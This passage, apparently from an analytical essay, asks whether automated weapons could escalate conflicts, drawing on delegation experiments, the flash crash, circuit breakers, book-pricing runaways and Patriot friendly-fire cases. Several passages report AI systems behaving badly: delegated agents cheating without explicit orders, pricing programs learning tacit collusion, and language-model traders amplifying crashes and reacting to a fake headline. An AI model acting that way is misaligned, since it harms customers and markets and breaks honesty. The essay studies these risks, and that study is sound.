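A more hopeful line of research suggests that people cooperate more when they instruct a machine beforehand than when they act for themselves. In *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch gave people a dilemma in which each driver could gain at the others' expense. People who programmed a self-driving car to make the choice cooperated more than people who made it as drivers. The researchers attributed this difference to programming making the immediate selfish reward less prominent.

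Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review similar experiments. In bargaining games, people acted more fairly through a programmed agent. In a game where groups had to reach a shared target or risk losing money, groups succeeded more often when their members used agents. One explanation is that the program commits people to a plan, so they cannot react emotionally to what others do halfway through. Even when participants could revise their programs, a bad first round seemed to influence them less than it influenced people who played directly.

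If this carried over to military rules, it would be an argument for delegation. An officer writing the rules in peacetime may be more willing to forgive some attacks, for example by ignoring one strike in three, than a captain whose ship has just been hit.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to military decisions, and none of the experiments in the review had a military setting. In the shared-target game, all the players lost if the group missed its target, and none could gain by disabling the others first. Deciding in advance may make a driver think about traffic as a whole, but it may make a naval planner think about the worst thing an enemy could do. RAND's players also chose how their machines would behave, and they used that choice to look tough.

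The review also reports that people cooperated less with autonomous agents than with other people, and were keen to exploit agents they expected to cooperate. Officers who know that the enemy's drones always hold back may press harder against them. Delegation also increased dishonesty, and people preferred agents that would cheat without being explicitly told to. A military equivalent might be an order to "protect the fleet at all costs", which lets a commander benefit from an aggressive system without writing an aggressive rule.

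Cooperation also depends on what each side expects the other to do. In the game between the two fleets, firing is the better choice only if the other fleet is more than 50 per cent likely to fire. If planning ahead lowered that likelihood from 60 to 40 per cent on both sides, each would wait only if it knew that the other's planners had become more restrained. De Melo and his colleagues' participants did not have to overcome that kind of suspicion.

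### Choices made without danger

Everyone in these studies knew that nobody would die, which could make players reckless or cautious. A team in a conference room can discuss a request for half an hour, and its members may not want to look bloodthirsty in front of colleagues. A captain who expects to be hit within 90 seconds has neither the time nor that kind of audience, so the unanimous preference for a human in the loop in Keating's game might be weaker at sea.

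How much the choice of participants matters depends on the question. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments which found that political elites generally respond to changes in a scenario in the same way as the public. However, the MPs in their own study differed from the public on whether automation made a threat more believable. Also, neither cadets nor MPs would set a ship's firing rules in a crisis.

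Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than its absolute numbers. If players are unusually cautious because the danger is imaginary, they should be cautious both when they lose a drone and when they lose a crewed aircraft, so the difference between the two may still be accurate. The MPs' estimate of a 39 per cent chance of nuclear war is an absolute number, so a similar bias would not cancel out. A comparison can still mislead if real fear would affect one case more than the other, as it might if the people aboard a lost aircraft were the players' friends.

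No experiment described here varied only the speed of the exchange. In a direct test, two groups of officers would write firing rules, and researchers would run the rules against each other, changing only how much time the officers had to cancel a shot. The researchers could repeat the test with officers who knew the interval when they wrote their rules and with officers who did not. Comparing the results would show whether shorter intervals lead to more escalation because people miss their chance to intervene, or because they write harsher rules when they expect to miss it.

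## What happens when automated systems react to each other

Programs have traded and set prices against each other for decades, and the records are detailed enough to test parts of the theory. Records of automated weapons are much sparser. The simplest test comes from a case involving two booksellers.

### A runaway at one round a day

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. One cost $1,730,045.91 and the other $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices for several days and worked out the cause, which he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later,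 bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Profnath presumably wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have bought profnath's if anyone had ordered one.

The two factors multiply to 1.2684, so each full round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. Starting from $2,198,177.95, two rounds bring the price to about $3,536,675, within a dollar of a price Eisen saw the next day. Ten rounds bring it to $23.7 million, and the price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93.

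This is a runaway in discrete steps. The product is 1.27, and Richardson's condition for stability requires it to be less than 1. As in his equations, one side alone could have prevented the runaway. If profnath had undercut bordeebook's price by more than 21 per cent, the product would have been below 1 despite bordeebook's markup. A fixed maximum price in either program would also have stopped the rise, even with a product above 1, but Eisen notes that neither program had such a sanity check.

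Speed did not cause this runaway. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Climbing from $134.97 to the peak takes 51 rounds, about seven weeks at one round a day and less than a minute at one round a second. If the prices had started near $134.97, the sellers would have had weeks to intervene. A slow exchange gives people time to restrain their machines, but this helps only if someone is monitoring them.

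### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of them within a quarter of an hour. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that autumn. They put the events in this order:

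1. At 2:32 p.m., after a nervous day, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them on, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
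3. The E-mini fell by about 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets passed the fall on to shares.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then began to recover.
5. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later.

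The second step contains a feedback loop. Suppose traders resell each contract so often that selling one adds m contracts to the next minute's volume. The program responds by selling 0.09m more, so its sales keep growing if m is above about 11. The program uses volume to measure how much the market can absorb, but part of that volume is its own contracts changing hands. A government makes the same mistake if it treats a rival's precautions as evidence of an attack when its own alert caused them.

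The instruction to ignore the price also mattered. The same company had earlier sold as many contracts with a method that considered price and time, and that sale took more than five hours. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The computers were equally fast in both cases, so the difference came largely from the goal people gave the program.

Researchers still dispute how much the other participants contributed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, compared the E-mini trades of 6 May with those of the three previous days. High-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Their programs did not need to malfunction to take part in the crash, and testing them on a calm day would have given little warning of it.

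In 2015 the US government blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, for contributing to the crash. Sarao had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini order at millisecond intervals and concluded that he very probably did not cause the crash, because his orders were too far from the current price to have much effect. Their data were consistent with the earlier official explanation.

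A third paper, *The Flash Crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen, points to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned, which left the seller relying on buyers in only one market. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, one of the pair concedes that the true cause is still not understood. A clash between two fleets would probably be even harder to explain, because investigators are unlikely to have a complete record of every action to the millisecond.

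*Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulated a market in which flash crashes appeared only when high-frequency traders took part. These traders also followed different rules from the slower ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

### Did five seconds stop it?

Duffy (2010) told Congress on the exchange's behalf that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 points after the pause and rose to 1,097 in three minutes. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), urged regulators to require similar brief pauses in all markets.

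The five-second pause was too short for most people to work out what was happening. If it helped, it did so mainly by interrupting the sales while new buy orders arrived. The pause was automatic and acted as fast as the reactions it restrained, and this kind of restraint promotes stability in Richardson's equations.

The timing does not prove that the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 had been arriving increasingly late since about the start of the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the data, and returned when they could see which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues leave open whether the delays were a cause or a symptom, and whether the pause was necessary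 for the labels to change.

If the data explanation is right, a military pause would do little unless it also cleared up what each side thought the other had done.

### The rush to sell before a halt

Longer market-wide trading halts may have a drawback, known as the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt know they will be unable to sell during it, whatever the news, so some sell beforehand, which pushes the price towards the level that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect from a model and tests for it in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the model predicted, when the market approached the trigger, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased.

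China's experience in 2016 fits this account. The country's new circuit breaker, set at a fall of 5 per cent, halted trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts did not stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in a small group of shares that hit their price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices grew sixfold as the market index came within 3 per cent of triggering a halt.

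The evidence from the United States in March 2020 is more favourable to halts. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 triggers a 15-minute halt there, and this happened four times in ten days as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market "without causing harm". Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to sell.

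Both bodies represent exchanges, which impose the halts. The sample is also a poor test of the magnet effect, since three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March the market crossed the threshold one second after it opened, which left almost no time for a rush during regular trading. Hui Chen, whose model predicts the rush, sees no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning that month and thinks it would probably have been fine without any halts. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen advises setting the trigger well outside a market's normal swings and looking for disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

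Trading halts do little to stop a fall that has a real cause. Falls in the S&P 500 triggered halts on four days in March 2020, and on three of them the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

Something similar happened in South Korea on 28 July 2026. The exchange first used "sidecars", which temporarily restrict trading by programs, but the main index kept falling. When it was down 8 per cent, the exchange stopped all trading for 20 minutes. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) attributed the fall to tension in the Middle East, oil prices and heavy selling of technology shares. Briefly restricting programs does not stop people from wanting to sell for such reasons. Another halt followed the next day, the eighth of the year according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).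 A further halt on 15 October also covered the smaller Kosdaq market. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) explains the rules.

The magnet effect is the more worrying part of this record for rival forces. Under the military circuit breaker that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposed, commanders who could watch the measure of escalation rise would know that a pause was coming, and those with attacks still to launch might hurry. They could have more to gain from acting early than traders do, because an early attack might decide a battle, while an early sale only saves a trader from being stuck with a share for 15 minutes.

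### Safeguards that make things worse

A safeguard can itself create a runaway. A stop-loss order sells a share automatically when its price falls by a set amount, to limit the owner's loss. The sale lowers the price further, which may trigger other owners' orders. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models such a cascade. Selling feeds on itself when a small fall triggers enough sales to cause a larger one, or in the paper's notation when

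λΦ′(z) > 1

Here λ is how strongly sales move the price, and Φ′(z) is how quickly the volume of triggered orders grows as losses increase from their current level z. This is the booksellers' condition, except that the strength of the reaction now depends on how far the price has fallen. A market with few orders near the current price and many slightly below it will absorb small shocks and collapse after a larger one. Military systems could have the same weakness if many of their rules share a trigger, such as the first confirmed hit on a ship, and exercises that stop short of that trigger would not reveal the weakness.

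*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested safeguards in a simulated market where up to 400 traders were language models. In one run, the models joined an outside program's heavy selling near the end and pushed the price from about $91 to $82. The models stopped deepening such falls once a rule made each one quit trading after losing 3 per cent of a full position. The rule worked because it halted a model without selling what it held. The equivalent for a weapon would be to hold fire when something seems wrong, instead of launching the remaining missiles before the enemy can destroy them.

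Even with the loss limit, a fake headline still crashed the market in 6 per cent of runs with 400 models, because the models sold before any of them had lost money. Requiring a second source for the news stopped the models from reacting to the headline, but it had no effect on the feedback that followed price shocks, because the models were then reacting to real prices.

The paper also recommends a fast halt based on fixed rules outside the language model, because the model is too slow to protect itself. These rules sometimes cause false halts. With the threshold set at three standard deviations, they halted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek an average of 0.6 times per calm hour. At five standard deviations, the rate fell to 0.2, but the rules gave less protection.

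### Pricing programs that settle

Fast interaction can also become stable. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) simulated a market in which simple learning programs competed as sellers. Each program tried different prices, recorded its profits and gradually chose the most profitable prices more often. The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, even though they had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate.

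The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and over the next several rounds both returned to the high price. The programs had in effect learned to retaliate and then forgive, much like some versions of tit-for-tat.

Some evidence of this comes from outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted the software. The rise took about a year to begin, which suggests the programs had to learn to keep prices higher. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so the evidence is indirect.

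When sellers' pricing algorithms avoid a price war, they show that machines reacting to each other need not escalate, even when each pursues only its own profit. For customers this is collusion, and regulators want to prevent it.

However, the conditions that produced this peace are hard to find in war. The simulated programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, with many bad outcomes during that time. At one round a second that takes days, so speed helps, but a navy cannot fight that many real battles to learn the value of restraint. Its systems would have to learn in simulation, against a guess at the enemy's software. Sellers also survive a rival's price cut and can retaliate, unlike a ship that has been sunk.

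### Patriot and other weapons that fired on allies

The best-documented failures of automated weapons involve friendly forces. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

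On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the commander had only ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the Patriot missile system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust it. It also noted that Patriots engaged nine missiles during a campaign in which allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Missiles were rare compared with allied flights, which is the problem that models of false alarms describe. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

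Neither shootdown led to an exchange, but an incident on 24 March came closer. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the plane's equipment warned the pilot that a radar was targeting him. He fired a radar-homing missile, which hit the Patriot's radar. Nobody was hurt. As in the hypothetical clash between fleets A and B, a machine's false classification provoked a real attack, but here a person decided to fire. The exchange ended there because the two sides were allies and had no reason to continue.

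A similar chain occurred at sea in February 1991. As an Iraqi missile approached the American battleship *Missouri*, the ship launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate *Jarrett*, which was in automatic mode, identified the chaff as a target and fired, hitting the *Missouri* with four rounds. The *Missouri* had no system set to return fire automatically. Between enemies following fleet B's rules, the same misreading of a defensive measure could have led to further exchanges of fire.

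### Opposing machines in combat

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of automated weapons on opposing sides escalating a fight by reacting to each other without people deciding on the steps.

A paper in The Forge, the Australian military's professional education site, tried to supply real examples of automation escalating conflicts, but people made the decisions in its main cases. In February 2018, for example, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone and bombed the Syrian base that had launched it. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, Israel struck Syrian air defences, and the exchange ended after Russia intervened. The paper argues plausibly that Iran would not have risked a crewed aircraft on such a mission. This is evidence that governments take more risks with drones because less is lost if a drone is shot down, but it doesn't show whether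 the speed of machine decisions causes escalation.

The Forge also attributes the *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 to an error by the ship's automated system. Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected correct information from that system, and their account fits the US Navy's investigation better. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing.

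Machines already meet in combat in a limited sense. In January 2024 a Phalanx on the American destroyer *Gravely* shot down a missile fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen when it was about a mile from the ship. In Ukraine, interceptor drones hunt Russian attack drones, though people usually steer them for most of the flight. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported an assault on Russian positions using only drones and ground robots, but people operated the machines remotely and the defenders were human. None of the attacking machines automatically escalated in response to the defence, so these cases lack the feedback loop that the models describe.

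The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such loops are unlikely. Armed forces keep their weapons' settings and logs secret, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether a person or a program ordered a particular shot. Most of these encounters also happened in wars where both sides were already trying to destroy each other. The flash war claim is about rivals at peace or in a limited clash, and few such rivals have yet let weapons that can attack each other operate at close range without human approval.

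### From markets to weapons

The condition for growth carries over most directly from markets to weapons, because it depends on the programs' rules and not on what they trade or fire. Engineers could test whether the condition holds by running their weapon's rules against a range of plausible opponents. They would have to guess at the enemy's rules, including any that become more aggressive only after a certain amount of damage.

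Markets have a natural way of correcting large disturbances that battles lack. When a share falls far below what the company is worth, traders can profit by buying it, which pushes the price back up. The E-mini's recovery depended on such buyers. In a battle, a fleet that has lost half its defences is a more attractive target than before, so heavy losses may lead to further attacks.

Exchanges can also undo part of the damage. After the flash crash, they cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. A government that sinks a ship by mistake can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot bring back the crew, and the other side may already have retaliated.

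Finally, no authority can halt two armed forces the way an exchange can halt trading. The booksellers had no such authority either, but one ended their price spiral by resetting its own price, and the other's program lowered its price in response. A fleet could end a spiral this way only if the enemy's rules reduced their response when the fleet reduced its own, and if the fleet could survive any weapons already in the air.
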